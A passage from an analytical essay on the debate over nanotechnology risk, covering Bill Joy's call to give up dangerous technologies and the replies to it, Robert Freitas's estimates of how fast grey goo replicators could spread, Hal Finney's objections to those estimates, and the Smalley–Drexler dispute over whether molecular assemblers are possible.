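Whether Merkle was right depends on how many people it takes to build an assembler. If it takes thousands of chemists and decades of work, a few rule-breakers won't manage it and an imperfect ban could last a long time, but if a small group can do it, such a ban will fail. Joy's claim about small groups doesn't support Merkle, because Joy meant that they could use the knowledge once it existed, and he wanted to prevent its discovery. Relinquishment makes most sense for a technology that is hard to invent and easy to copy, and assemblers may well be one.

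### Regulators, protesters and the rest of society

Hughes accepted Joy's fears but thought a ban was hopeless. He argued that governments had never managed to completely prohibit a technology that also had uses they wanted. A ban would also stop research on defences against the states and terrorists who ignored it, and the banned technologies might help people survive natural dangers such as new diseases. He proposed international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and track dangerous equipment, backed by economic sanctions and ultimately military force.

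Governments and companies would be more likely to accept this plan than a ban, since they could keep the benefits, but in one respect it would be harder to enforce. Under a ban, any assembler laboratory breaks the rules, whereas under this plan inspectors would have to distinguish a licensed purpose from a hidden one, in premises much smaller than a nuclear plant. Hughes conceded that people can deceive any monitoring system and that his agencies might sound as quixotic as the abolition he rejected.

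John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy had focused so closely on the machines that he overlooked the society around them. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled forecasts from the 1950s that every home would have a small nuclear power plant. The forecasters had not allowed for protesters, regulators, treaties or the people living near Three Mile Island. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until consumers began boycotting them. Simulations that Drexler and Merkle had run at Xerox's research centre convinced Brown and Duguid that nanomachines were feasible in theory, but nobody had laid out a detailed route from a simulation to a working system.

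The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. Public pressure slowed the construction of reactors, which are enormous, expensive and easy to picket, but it did not prevent the arms race, which was the part of nuclear history that worried Joy.

A longer reply by Brown and Duguid (2001), *Don't Count Society Out*, addressed the grey goo scenario more directly. They pointed out that nothing replicates without suitable surroundings. An Australasian seaweed that had escaped from aquariums was spreading along the coasts of France and California, but only because it had found a congenial place with no predators. Artificial replicators would start out far more fragile. They quoted Merkle, who said it was difficult enough to design a system that could copy itself in a controlled environment, let alone one as adaptable as a living thing. This is a strong answer to Joy's worry about an accidental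 "Oops", because a machine that can survive only in a tank cannot take over the world, but it is a weaker answer to the risk that somebody sets out to design a hardy one.

In 2000 Brown and Duguid wrote that Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had helped to prevent the disasters they predicted by prompting society to act. They called these predictions "self-unfulfilling prophecies" and added Joy's to the list. Their account of Malthus a year later does not support this. By his reasoning, population would have grown 256-fold by 2000 and food production only nine-fold. Population in fact grew about sixfold. They attributed the difference to better farming and to city life, which made large families less necessary. Neither depended on anyone heeding Malthus. The only effect they traced to him was that his extrapolations gave a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. They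 feared that exaggerating the new threats could likewise make civil liberties seem expendable.

### What Joy did with the warning

Joy kept up the warning until at least 2006, though he changed what he asked people to do about it. Dixon (2000) reported in *Our Technological Future* that by October 2000 Joy was giving talks or writing follow-up articles at least once a week. Joy also suggested that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take up the subject alongside its work with the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought people together to discuss arms control since 1957. In December 2001 he appeared with Kurzweil on the Hoover Institution's discussion programme *Future Shock* (2001).

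Joy left Sun in September 2003. Asked that December in Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* whether he was more or less worried than in 2000, he said his biggest worry had been that people were not paying attention. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed that, he said, though he was not sure that people had learned the right lessons. Since the technologies would not stop on their own, he thought people should do whatever they could "to give the good guys a head start", whereas in 2000 he had wanted to give the technologies up. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* welcomed the remark, which is close to Drexler's hope that a trustworthy "leading force" would reach assemblers first.

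Joy also turned to biology and dangerous information. Hughes reports that in 2005 Joy and Kurzweil condemned the online publication of the 1918 influenza virus genome, which they considered a recipe for bioterrorism, and called for international agreements to limit such publications. This was a much narrower relinquishment than the essay had seemed to propose, and Kurzweil could accept it. In *How much do we need to know?*, Huang (2006) described Joy's message as a call to limit access to information and technologies that could give malign individuals unprecedented power.

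Singularity Weblog's *Bill Joy At TED* describes a later talk in which Joy seemed to have gone from pessimist to "cautiously optimistic agnostic". But Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* quotes him from the same talk as saying that using technology to improve education, the environment and the response to pandemics would not solve the larger problem he had described in *Wired*, because "you can't solve a problem with the management of technology with more technology".

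## Robert Freitas's 2000 calculation of how fast replicators could spread

When Joy wrote that grey goo could follow from a laboratory accident, nobody had published an estimate of how fast replicators could spread outdoors. Drexler's 1986 figures applied only to machines floating in ready-made chemicals. Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, published an estimate that spring. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how long replicators would need to turn the living world into copies of themselves, and which physical limits would slow them down. Michael Butler (2001), who took part in an email list on future technology, called it the first publication that might qualify as research on grey goo and encouraged a correspondent to look for flaws in it.

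Freitas called the process "global ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem. Replicators would eat living matter because it supplies carbon to build with and chemical energy to run on. Ordinary rock contains several hundred times less carbon by weight and almost no usable energy, so replicators would not go on to eat the planet, although Drexler's arithmetic might suggest they would. Freitas put the weight of all living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. About 23 percent of that is carbon, so replicators made mostly of carbon could weigh at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total.

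Freitas disagreed with Joy about the risk of an accident. He wrote that a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would take long and deliberate work, and was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". This was an engineer's judgement, while his calculations are about what would happen if somebody built one.

### Two hours without obstacles

Freitas began by ignoring every limit except the supply of carbon. Suppose each replicator takes a time τ to build its own weight in new machinery, and every new part starts work at once. Then a starting weight M₀ grows after a time *t* to

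M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

This is slightly faster than the doubling formula, in which a copy does nothing until it is complete. Solving for the time gives

t = τ × ln(M / M₀)

Freitas's smallest plausible replicator had 70 million atoms, less than half of Drexler's lowest estimate, and weighed 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Growing from one such machine to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms means multiplying the weight about 7 × 10³² times. The natural logarithm of that number is about 76, so the conversion takes 76 copying times.

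Replicators that copied themselves in one second would convert the biosphere in 76 seconds. Freitas thought copying that fast was probably out of reach, because the machine's arms would have to move a hundred times faster than in Drexler's designs, which would overheat the machine and make it less reliable. He considered a copying time of 100 seconds more reasonable, in which case the conversion would take 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. For comparison, the fastest-growing bacteria need 15 to 20 minutes per generation and can digest only certain foods.

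### Distance and scarce elements

Replicators also have to reach their food. Freitas assumed that they would drift on the wind at about 10 metres per second, which would take them from a single release point to the far side of the world in roughly a month. The time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of release points. With 100 points spread evenly around the globe it drops to three days, with 10,000 to six hours, and with a million to 40 minutes. He imagined aircraft scattering replicators as they scatter leaflets in wartime. Distance would therefore slow an accident, which starts in one place, much more than a planned attack. A later essay, *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, gives a similar figure of about 90 minutes, or 50 doublings, for seeds already spread through the biomass.

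Scarce elements might slow replicators too. Freitas took three published designs for molecular machine parts, a motion controller, a pump and a gear, and compared their composition with that of the human body, which he used as a stand-in for living matter. The parts were 4 to 8 percent sulphur by weight, compared with about 0.2 percent for the body. A replicator with the same composition as the parts would have to process 19 to 41 times its own weight of food to collect enough sulphur, and its copying time would lengthen in proportion. A shortage of iron similarly limits the growth of plankton in parts of the open ocean.

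Even the full factor of 41 would only lengthen two hours to about three and a half days, which is still Drexler's "matter of days". The limit is also easy to avoid, because Freitas expected designers to deal with shortages of phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine by choosing different materials, and he gave no reason why a replicator must contain sulphur.

### Waste heat

Freitas considered heat a more serious limit. Breaking molecules apart and rebuilding them gives off heat, so a planet covered in active replicators would warm up. Above 100°C, water boils, so replicators could no longer use chemistry that takes place in solution. By about 230°C, wood and paper start to burn.

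Freitas measured inefficiency in megajoules of heat per kilogram of finished product (MJ/kg). Drexler had estimated about 100 MJ/kg for ordinary methods in systems not designed to save energy. Burning a kilogram of wood releases about 19 MJ.

The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and the amount rises with the fourth power of the surface temperature. Freitas calculated that a surface at T kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273) would radiate 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts. Sunlight already supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of that, and the replicators can add only the difference. If their last round of copying releases E joules, the shortest time it can take is

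t = E ÷ (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

At 300 K, or 27°C, the surface radiates about 2.27 × 10¹⁷ watts, which leaves 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts for the replicators' heat. Freitas estimated that the last round of replication would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, at 100 MJ/kg. Dividing that energy by the 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts gives about 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months.

Each earlier doubling involves half as many machines as the next, so it can run twice as fast without overheating the surface. All the doublings together take about twice as long as the last one, a total Freitas rounded to seven months. Heat begins to slow the replicators when they weigh 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001 percent of the living world, with 17 doublings still to go. With plenty of release points, they could reach that weight in less than two hours.

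He also considered a stealthy spread. His formula gives a surface temperature of 281 K without replicators, and he thought a rise of about 4°C was near the threshold at which climate scientists would notice at once. At that higher temperature, 285 K, the last round takes about 20 months. Including the earlier rounds, as he did in his seven-month figure, would bring the total to more than three years.

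All these times are proportional to the energy assumed. Freitas's figures for the last round alone, converted from seconds, show how much depends on it:

| Surface temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | about 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | nearly 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

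Drexler thought 0.1 MJ/kg might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Freitas expected early machines to waste energy, especially if they had to digest many different materials, such as bark and beetles.

If the replicators' heat reached the oceans, the water could absorb it with hardly any warming. But replicators feeding on leaves and bark would sit in a thin layer of still air, which conducts heat poorly. Freitas concluded that most of the heat would stay where the replicators were.

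### Hal Finney's objections

Hal Finney, a programmer on the same email list as Butler, replied within weeks. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly been conducted in generalities, but attacked his conclusions. Finney called the 20-month scenario absurd because it assumes that replicators could eat the whole biosphere without anyone noticing anything but the temperature, when people would also notice the loss of a city like New York.

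Finney mainly objected to the figure of 100 MJ/kg. Drexler had estimated it for systems whose designers did not care about saving energy, but the designer of a stealthy weapon would care a great deal. Freitas had also calculated that plants use 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, so he was assuming that advanced nanotechnology would be less energy-efficient than plants. Finney pointed out that at 10 MJ/kg, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

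The comparison with plants is shaky. A kilogram of carbon in sugar holds about 40 MJ, so Freitas's figure seems to measure the energy plants store, not the energy they waste. But Finney's argument does not depend on plants. The warning time depends directly on the replicator's efficiency, which nobody could know without a design.

The seven-month estimate has another weakness, which Finney did not raise. Freitas reached 5 × 10²³ joules by multiplying 100 MJ/kg by the mass of the entire biosphere, although he had said that less than a quarter of that mass could become replicators. Elsewhere in the paper he calculated that burning every living thing would release only about 10²³ joules. Replicators cannot give off more heat than their fuel contains, and his formula counts sunlight separately. A surface at 300 K could shed an extra 10²³ joules in about three weeks. Replicators that ran out of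 fuel before finishing would then depend on sunlight, which would limit their speed.

Robert Bradbury (2000), who had reviewed drafts of the paper, defended it on the list. Evolution had spent billions of years making living things efficient, he wrote, and early nanotechnology would not match them overnight. He knew of no evidence that a machine could be both efficient and fast, because methods that waste little energy work slowly. This is the best reply to Finney on efficiency, though it applies only to early machines. Bradbury admitted that he had at first thought 20 months was far too fast and "we are all doomed". He changed his mind after considering how people could watch for replicators and respond.

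Later the same day Finney made a more damaging point, that replicators could kill everything long before the heat limit would let them finish eating it. He imagined an attacker who spreads billions of seeds around the world and lets them multiply until the surface reaches the boiling point of water. The 4°C warning would come when they had converted about a millionth of the biosphere. By his reckoning, going from there to 100°C takes about 70 times as much power, or six to seven more doublings, which would take about ten minutes at 100 seconds each. (Less rounded figures give closer to 40 times, or a little over five doublings.) The replicators would need another three weeks to finish eating, but the heat would already have killed everything.

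Faster replicators run hotter and are therefore easier to detect, as Freitas wrote, but they also leave less time between detection and disaster.

Bradbury replied that replicators could not grow evenly, because deserts, polar regions and oceans offer too little food or energy. Defenders could watch for hot spots, and a worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments could detect the gases that replicators released. Weapons in space or on the ground could then destroy the outbreaks. Finney thought this might work against a few hundred hot spots but not against billions. An instrument a thousand times more sensitive would detect the replicators only ten doublings earlier, or about 17 minutes at 100 seconds per doubling.

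### The defenders' machines

Freitas argued that defenders would have three advantages while the attacking machines were still multiplying. They could build and position their own machines beforehand. Those machines would only have to fight, while the attackers would also have to copy themselves. And wrecking a complicated machine takes less effort than building one.

To show how much surveillance this might need, he worked out how to protect every plant, animal and fungus on Earth. About 10²¹ tiny robots would inspect each cell of these organisms for 100 seconds, roughly once a year. Together the robots would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts, a thousandth of the power that people generate.

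Finney considered this among the most sophisticated applications of nanotechnology imaginable. Freitas had matched it against attackers that used energy less efficiently than a green plant. Finney wrote that grey goo "could have wiped out the world ten times over" before anybody could finish such a system. Bradbury answered that a defence could start with existing heat and gas sensors and grow more elaborate as the threat did. That works if attackers and defenders advance at about the same rate. The paper assumed this without arguing for it, whereas Drexler had expected the attackers to come first.

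Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000), then a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, doubted that attackers would behave as simply as Freitas's model required. If robots in the body could detect hostile replicators, the replicators might detect the robots and hide. He wrote that people cannot reliably protect their own computers, although they control everything that happens inside them.

### Gray dust

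Freitas also looked at replicators that would first multiply on something other than living matter. Some might feed on methane under the sea floor, and he calculated that their heat would be detectable once they together weighed about 20,000 tonnes. Others might grow on bare rock like lichens, powered by sunlight, and take at least two and a half years to match the weight of all living things.

His airborne case is far more alarming. Replicators made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which he called "gray dust", could take all their materials from the air and their energy from the sun. Carbon dioxide is scarce in air, so the supply of carbon would limit how fast they could copy themselves. Smaller machines would copy themselves faster because they have more surface for their weight, but they would need a shield against ultraviolet light, which limits how small they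 can be. Freitas settled on a machine 275 nanometres in radius that would copy itself in 2,750 seconds, or about 46 minutes.

If the dust grew from one such machine, and ignoring the time it takes to spread around the world, it would dim sunlight by 1 percent after 1.85 days and, by his approximation, block the sun completely after 2.0 days. He assumed that existing instruments would detect the dust at 1 percent dimming, which leaves about three and a half hours of warning before full darkness. At that point the air would hold about as much dust by weight as the air of an ordinary industrial city.

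His approximation treats the machines as if none overlapped. Because some would, about a third of direct sunlight would still get through a layer that thick. But the dust would add roughly another layer every 46 minutes, so correcting for overlap changes the timing only slightly.

To remove the dust, Freitas proposed launching 88 kilograms of non-replicating robots from each of a million sites around the world. The robots would form a fine mesh over the whole planet and sink through the atmosphere, filtering out the dust in about 24 hours. The dust would have blocked the sun long before the first sweep ended, but without sunlight it would also have stopped growing exponentially, and Freitas thought the defenders could then catch up. He suggested that far more mesh could filter the whole atmosphere in about 15 minutes. The defenders would also have to check birds and insects, and each person's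 lungs might hold about 10,000 of the machines.

Finney noted that if the net missed any replicators, the defenders would have to start again. He wrote that people had "better hope that it's not possible to build CHON replicators", meaning ones made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. He doubted it was possible, since most designs needed other elements. Freitas also thought it would be very difficult, though one of his three sample parts was already 91 percent CHON by weight.

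This case fits badly with the claim in Freitas's abstract that every scenario he examined seemed to permit early detection and rapid defence. Three and a half hours' warning is early only if people have already built the defenders, stationed them around the world and given somebody authority to launch them. Freitas suggested that dust monitors like those in computer-chip factories might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of full darkness. That would extend the warning to about 14 hours, if someone developed monitors that could tell a replicator from ordinary dust.

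### The moratorium, and Joy's answer

Freitas recommended "an immediate international moratorium" on experiments with artificial life in non-biological hardware, which he defined narrowly as autonomous machines that forage and copy themselves. Biologists would continue to work under existing guidelines, and researchers could still simulate replicators on computers. He also recommended constant infrared surveillance of the Earth by satellite and a long-term research programme on defences.

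The moratorium would have had almost no effect on nanotechnologists' work, since none of them could build such a machine. Yudkowsky still objected that announcing it might provoke a media uproar and a ban on the whole field. He preferred voluntary guidelines from the Foresight Institute.

In an article later in 2000, quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy still called a shield of defensive nanomachines "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it". Freitas had partly addressed this fear by proposing defenders that could not copy themselves, so a faulty one could not multiply. But if robots regularly visited every cell of every animal, one design error could affect all those cells at once.

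Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, agreed with Hughes that a ban on the research would fail and mostly hold back people building defences. He wanted governments to ban unsafe machines and permit safe ones, much as they allow paper aeroplanes and restrict ballistic missiles. Safe replicators would combine Merkle's broadcast architecture with a synthetic "vitamin". Freitas conceded that criminals and rogue states break bans, so he still wanted surveillance and defences ready in advance.

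He also quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who recalled that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later fell on London. The example is weak evidence because the ban did not cover the British government, which was free to develop rockets in the seven decades before the attacks.

Joy and Freitas agreed that nobody should build a replicator able to live in the wild, but they disagreed about related research. Freitas's calculation could not settle that disagreement because it compares attackers with defenders who have already done the research.

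### What numbers can say about a machine nobody has built

Some parts of the calculation apply to any replicator. It cannot contain more carbon than it finds, and its waste heat must dissipate. These limits are useful because they apply even when the replicator's design is unknown, and they corrected the idea that goo could consume the entire planet, including its rock.

The times are much less certain, because they depend on figures for a design that does not exist. Freitas's wasteful machine would take seven months, while Drexler's ideal one would take less than six hours. The calculation also does not include the probability that anyone will build either machine.

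Yudkowsky pointed out that engineers who want to show that a nanomachine could work make pessimistic assumptions, such as that a single hit from ultraviolet light would destroy it. If the design survives those assumptions, it will probably work. Showing that a replicator cannot spread quickly requires the opposite assumptions, because a tougher machine needs less shielding and can be smaller and faster. Freitas used the single-hit assumption to set limits on his gray dust. The difference is modest in this case. If the machine could survive a thousand hits, his formula would make it about 30 percent smaller, and the warning time would fall from three and a half hours to about two and a half.

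The same problem is much more serious for the 100 MJ/kg figure. Drexler chose it as a value engineers could easily achieve, but Freitas used it to estimate the best an attacker could do.

Freitas therefore revised the grey goo warning without refuting it. He replaced "in a matter of days" with a range of times and argued that people could be safe if they kept watch and prepared defences. Bradbury read the paper the same way, adding that people who failed to prepare might be overwhelmed.

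Freitas later pursued a possibility that would make these timings irrelevant. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Launch of NanoShield Fund* (2008), he had preliminary evidence that building with diamond, molecule by molecule, might be too unreliable at ordinary outdoor temperatures to sustain a threat to human existence. The foundation, which campaigns against such threats, was raising money for him to study the question, and a proposal that seems to be for this study set a budget of $30,000. If he was right, a nanofactory could still do the delicate steps in a refrigerated chamber, but a diamond replicator loose in a forest would fail because its chemistry would be too unreliable.

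## Richard Smalley's argument that assemblers are impossible

Freitas disputed how fast grey goo could spread, but he accepted that somebody might one day build it. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University in Houston, thought that nobody ever could. Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. He became interested in nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991, and later became a leading advocate of a national research programme.

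### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley made his case in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), a short article for a special issue of Scientific American. He began with an assembler that places up to a billion atoms a second. Alone, it would need about 19 million years to place the 6 × 10²³ atoms in 12 grams of carbon. But if it was made of a billion atoms, as Drexler estimated, it could copy itself in a second. After a minute of doubling there would be about a billion billion assemblers, which together could place the same number of atoms in half a millisecond.

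Smalley therefore had no quarrel with the arithmetic of doubling. His assembler was in fact a thousand times faster than Drexler's, and Drexler and seven colleagues replied that a machine running at that speed would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. Smalley's objection was about chemistry. In the extracts that Finney posted to his email list, it runs as follows:

1. The electrons that bond an atom to its neighbours are sensitive to the exact position of every atom close by.
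2. A machine that puts an atom in place must therefore control all the nearby atoms too, and needs an extra arm for each.
3. The reaction happens in a space about a nanometre across. The arms are themselves made of atoms, so there is no room for them all. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem.
4. The atoms of the arm will stick to the atom it is carrying, so the arm often cannot let go in the right spot. This is the "sticky fingers" problem.

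Smalley called both problems fundamental and concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

Smalley was right that nearby atoms shift during a reaction, but it does not follow that an assembler must control each one. Their bonds limit where they can go, and a designer can look for reactions in which they settle into the right places without help. The sticky fingers problem affects only some reactions, because a tool can release its load if the load binds more strongly to the thing under construction than to the tool. Smalley wrote that release would "often" be impossible, but an assembler would need only enough reactions where release works to build its parts.

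Experimenters had already managed one such reaction. In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues in Berlin used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a needle ending in a few atoms, to carry out every step of a simple reaction on cold copper. With that one needle they knocked an iodine atom off each of two molecules, dragged the remaining carbon rings together and joined them.

### The ribosome as a counterexample

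The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Drexler was a research fellow, posted replies to Smalley and to George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist who had criticised assemblers in the same issue, according to Foresight Institute's *IMM responds to critics in Scientific American*. The reply to Smalley relied mainly on the example of the ribosome, which every living cell depends on. A ribosome holds an amino acid against the end of a growing protein, joins the two, and moves on to the next amino acid in an order set by a strand of RNA. If fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles to building molecules by position, ribosomes could not work.

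Drexler repeated the point in an open letter to Smalley in April 2003. The trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed it on 1 December with three further letters, two by Smalley and one by Drexler. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the exchange. Drexler wrote that he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, not individual atoms, and that his assemblers did not need what he called "Smalley fingers". He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man. He also quoted a remark that a scientist who says something is impossible is "probably wrong". According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Smalley had made that remark in October 2000.

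The ribosome shows that the finger problems are not fundamental. It is much weaker evidence that the machines Drexler had in mind could work, because a ribosome works in water, makes only one kind of product and depends on a living cell for its supplies. Smalley based his next letter on these differences.

### What can a machine make without water?

Smalley apologised for any offence and said that Drexler seemed to agree that finger-type assemblers would never work. He also accepted that a machine using something like enzymes could do precise chemistry. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that took molecular manufacturing seriously, treated this as a decisive concession in a statement reprinted in Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial*.

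But Smalley had moved on to a harder objection, asking where the machine would get its enzymes, how it would pick the right one, and how it would notice that one was damaged. He also questioned what it could build. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they cannot make anything that water destroys, and that no organism makes crystalline silicon, steel or titanium. A water-based machine would have the weaknesses of living things and could make little that they cannot, while any other kind would need chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

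Smalley overstated the first part. Kurzweil's *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* cites experiments in which enzymes worked without water as a solvent. Chemists also routinely make silicon and diamond without enzymes, but as bulk crystals and films rather than the intricate parts a machine would need.

The dilemma is weaker still as an argument against grey goo, because the limits Smalley described apply to products such as radios and lasers, which grey goo would not have to make. It would have to copy itself out of living matter, which bacteria already do in water, using enzymes and ribosomes. A water-based replicator could dry out or starve, but germs can too, and they still spread. Since 2024, biologists have warned about mirror-image bacteria, which would be water-based replicators.

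Drexler instead answered that molecular manufacturing was mechanical, and that the "nanofactories" he now proposed would contain no enzymes, living cells or roaming nanobots. Conveyors and positioning devices, rather than a liquid, would bring the reacting molecules together. This mechanical control would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. The machine would also hold the right pair in the best alignment while they vibrated against each other more than a trillion times a second. Chemical groups built in beside the reaction site could serve some of the functions that water serves for an enzyme. He expected millions of reliable steps a second, and cited his 1992 book *Nanosystems* for the analysis.

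*Nanosystems* included a design for a robot arm 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, with about four million atoms in 49 parts, not counting the base. Drexler calculated that it might make only one error in 10¹⁵ operations, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. Steven Edwards complained in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that Drexler had given the number of atoms without saying which atoms they were or how anyone would put them together.

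The arm Drexler was defending by December 2003 would work in a vacuum and take its instructions from outside, so it could not have operated in the open. Smalley was still attacking the free-ranging replicator that Drexler described in 1986. Even if Drexler was right about the chemistry, his answer left open whether anyone could build that replicator.

### "You and people around you have scared our children"

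Smalley's final letter was angrier. He wrote that two molecules, like a boy and a girl, do not bond as desired just because somebody pushes them together. A robot arm would cause a reaction, he argued, but usually the wrong one, because the reacting atoms have to follow one particular path among many. Guiding them would take a tool very like an enzyme, and that tool would need a liquid to work in. He had never seen a convincing argument that mechanical positioning could reliably carry out more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

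This is Smalley's best scientific point, and it differs from what he had written in 2001. If he is claiming that only a short list of reactions will work, chemists can investigate that one reaction at a time. He then weakened the letter by telling Drexler that failing to provide a working strategy meant implicitly agreeing that the idea could not work. The lack of a plan is a good reason to doubt that assemblers will arrive soon, but it does not show that they are impossible.

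Smalley ended by describing a talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston. Hundreds of them had written essays on why they were "nanogeeks", and he had read the best 30. Almost half of those treated self-replicating nanobots as a real possibility, and most of their writers were very anxious about the machines spreading everywhere. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote, and he asked other chemists to help him show them that there would be no such monster. The essays show that the fear had reached some classrooms, but 30 prize essays by children keen on nanotechnology can't establish how common it was.

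Smalley argued both that assemblers were impossible and that talking about them did harm. These claims are consistent, because a false alarm can frighten children and lose research its funding even if nobody is in danger. But the charge of harm depends on the claim of impossibility. If the danger were real, frightening people about it might be justified.

Smalley had an interest in the outcome. While defending the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), he had called nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy", according to Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*. Baum reported that Smalley believed speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. The Foresight Institute cited this worry to explain why he still rejected molecular manufacturing after giving up the finger argument. The worry may explain his tone, but it doesn't affect whether his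 chemical arguments are correct.

Drexler also had a stake in the dispute. He wanted government money for molecular manufacturing, and he argued that its dangers were a reason to fund it, since failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament. His case for funding depended on assemblers being both possible and dangerous. He also warned that calming the public by falsely claiming that assemblers were impossible would expose researchers to a backlash later, and Kurzweil also expected Smalley's reassurance to backfire.

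### The National Research Council's review

Both of Drexler's letters asked for an independent scientific review, and Congress had just ordered something close to one. A December 2003 law required the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to examine whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. The council reported on the question in a chapter of *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Smalley had died in October 2005, before the report was published.

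In self-assembly, molecules moving at random settle into a stable structure, as water does when it forms ice crystals. The committee found this feasible for materials and simple devices, which companies were already making that way. It judged self-assembly unlikely to work on its own for complicated products because the process does not correct mistakes.

The same arithmetic applies to an assembler. If each of *n* steps goes wrong with probability ε, the chance of a perfect product is

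(1 − ε)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nε)

Drexler's replicator would contain a billion atoms, placed one at a time. With one mistake per million steps, each copy would contain about a thousand mistakes, and practically no copy would be perfect. At Drexler's calculated rate of one in 10¹⁵, only one copy in a million would contain a mistake. A design with spare parts could tolerate some errors, but the two rates differ by a factor of a billion, and nobody had measured the rate for a machine of this kind.

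The committee went beyond its instructions to consider machines that would build complex objects with molecular precision, including Drexler's. It found that his technical arguments used accepted science. But it knew of no experiments that would support a reliable prediction, and it placed the work outside the mainstream of science and engineering. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket and to studies of "space elevators" that would hang from cables nobody can make. The tools for building the molecular machines did not exist, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it.

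The National Academies report concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency that molecular manufacturing systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* emphasised this recommendation.

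The committee therefore did not endorse Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible, but it also did not conclude that Drexler's machines would work. Because it was assessing factories, it did not consider whether a replicator could survive outdoors.

### Placing atoms with probe microscopes

Three lines of laboratory work are relevant to the question. The oldest uses probe microscopes like Hla's. By 2006, according to the National Research Council, experimenters had mostly placed metal atoms on smooth metal surfaces, in patterns that were stable only at very low temperatures. Others had made more durable structures by covering a silicon crystal with a single layer of hydrogen, removing chosen hydrogen atoms with current from the microscope's needle, and using the gaps to put single phosphorus atoms at selected places in the crystal.

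A later experiment bears directly on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. In *Complex Patterning by Vertical Interchange Atom Manipulation Using Atomic Force Microscopy* (2008), Sugimoto, Pou, Custance and colleagues reported pressing a needle gently against a surface so that an atom on its tip changed places with one underneath. At room temperature, they wrote the chemical symbol for silicon in silicon atoms among tin ones. The needle both picked up atoms and released them, so sticky fingers did not stop it.

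Albrecht, Fatayer, Pozo and colleagues (2022), in *Selectivity in single-molecule reactions by tip-induced redox chemistry*, used voltage pulses from a needle to rearrange the bonds in a single molecule. By changing the voltage, they could favour one product over another. Smalley had expected the wrong reaction most of the time. The experimenters had some control over the outcome, but only for one carefully selected molecule near absolute zero.

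All this work needs very clean surroundings. In a paper for the Foresight Institute's *Working Group Proceedings Nanotechnology Roadmap* (2007), John Randall of Zyvex Labs explained that atomically precise assembly requires highly purified ingredients and either highly purified solvents or an ultra-high vacuum, to keep out stray atoms and molecules. No probe microscope has built another one. The microscope needs a laboratory, a power supply and people or computers to guide it, and it is vastly bigger than anything it makes. Even at one atom a second, a microscope would take about 32 years to place the billion atoms of Drexler's replicator.

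### Molecular machines that chemists can program

Chemists have also made machines out of single molecules. Lewandowski, De Bo, Ward and colleagues (2013), in *Sequence-Specific Peptide Synthesis by an Artificial Small-Molecule Machine*, threaded a ring onto a rod that carried amino acids. As the ring moved along the rod, it picked up the amino acids one by one and joined them in order, somewhat as a ribosome does. About 10¹⁸ of these machines working in parallel produced a few milligrams of product. Each machine removes the amino acids from its rod as it goes, so it can make its product only once.

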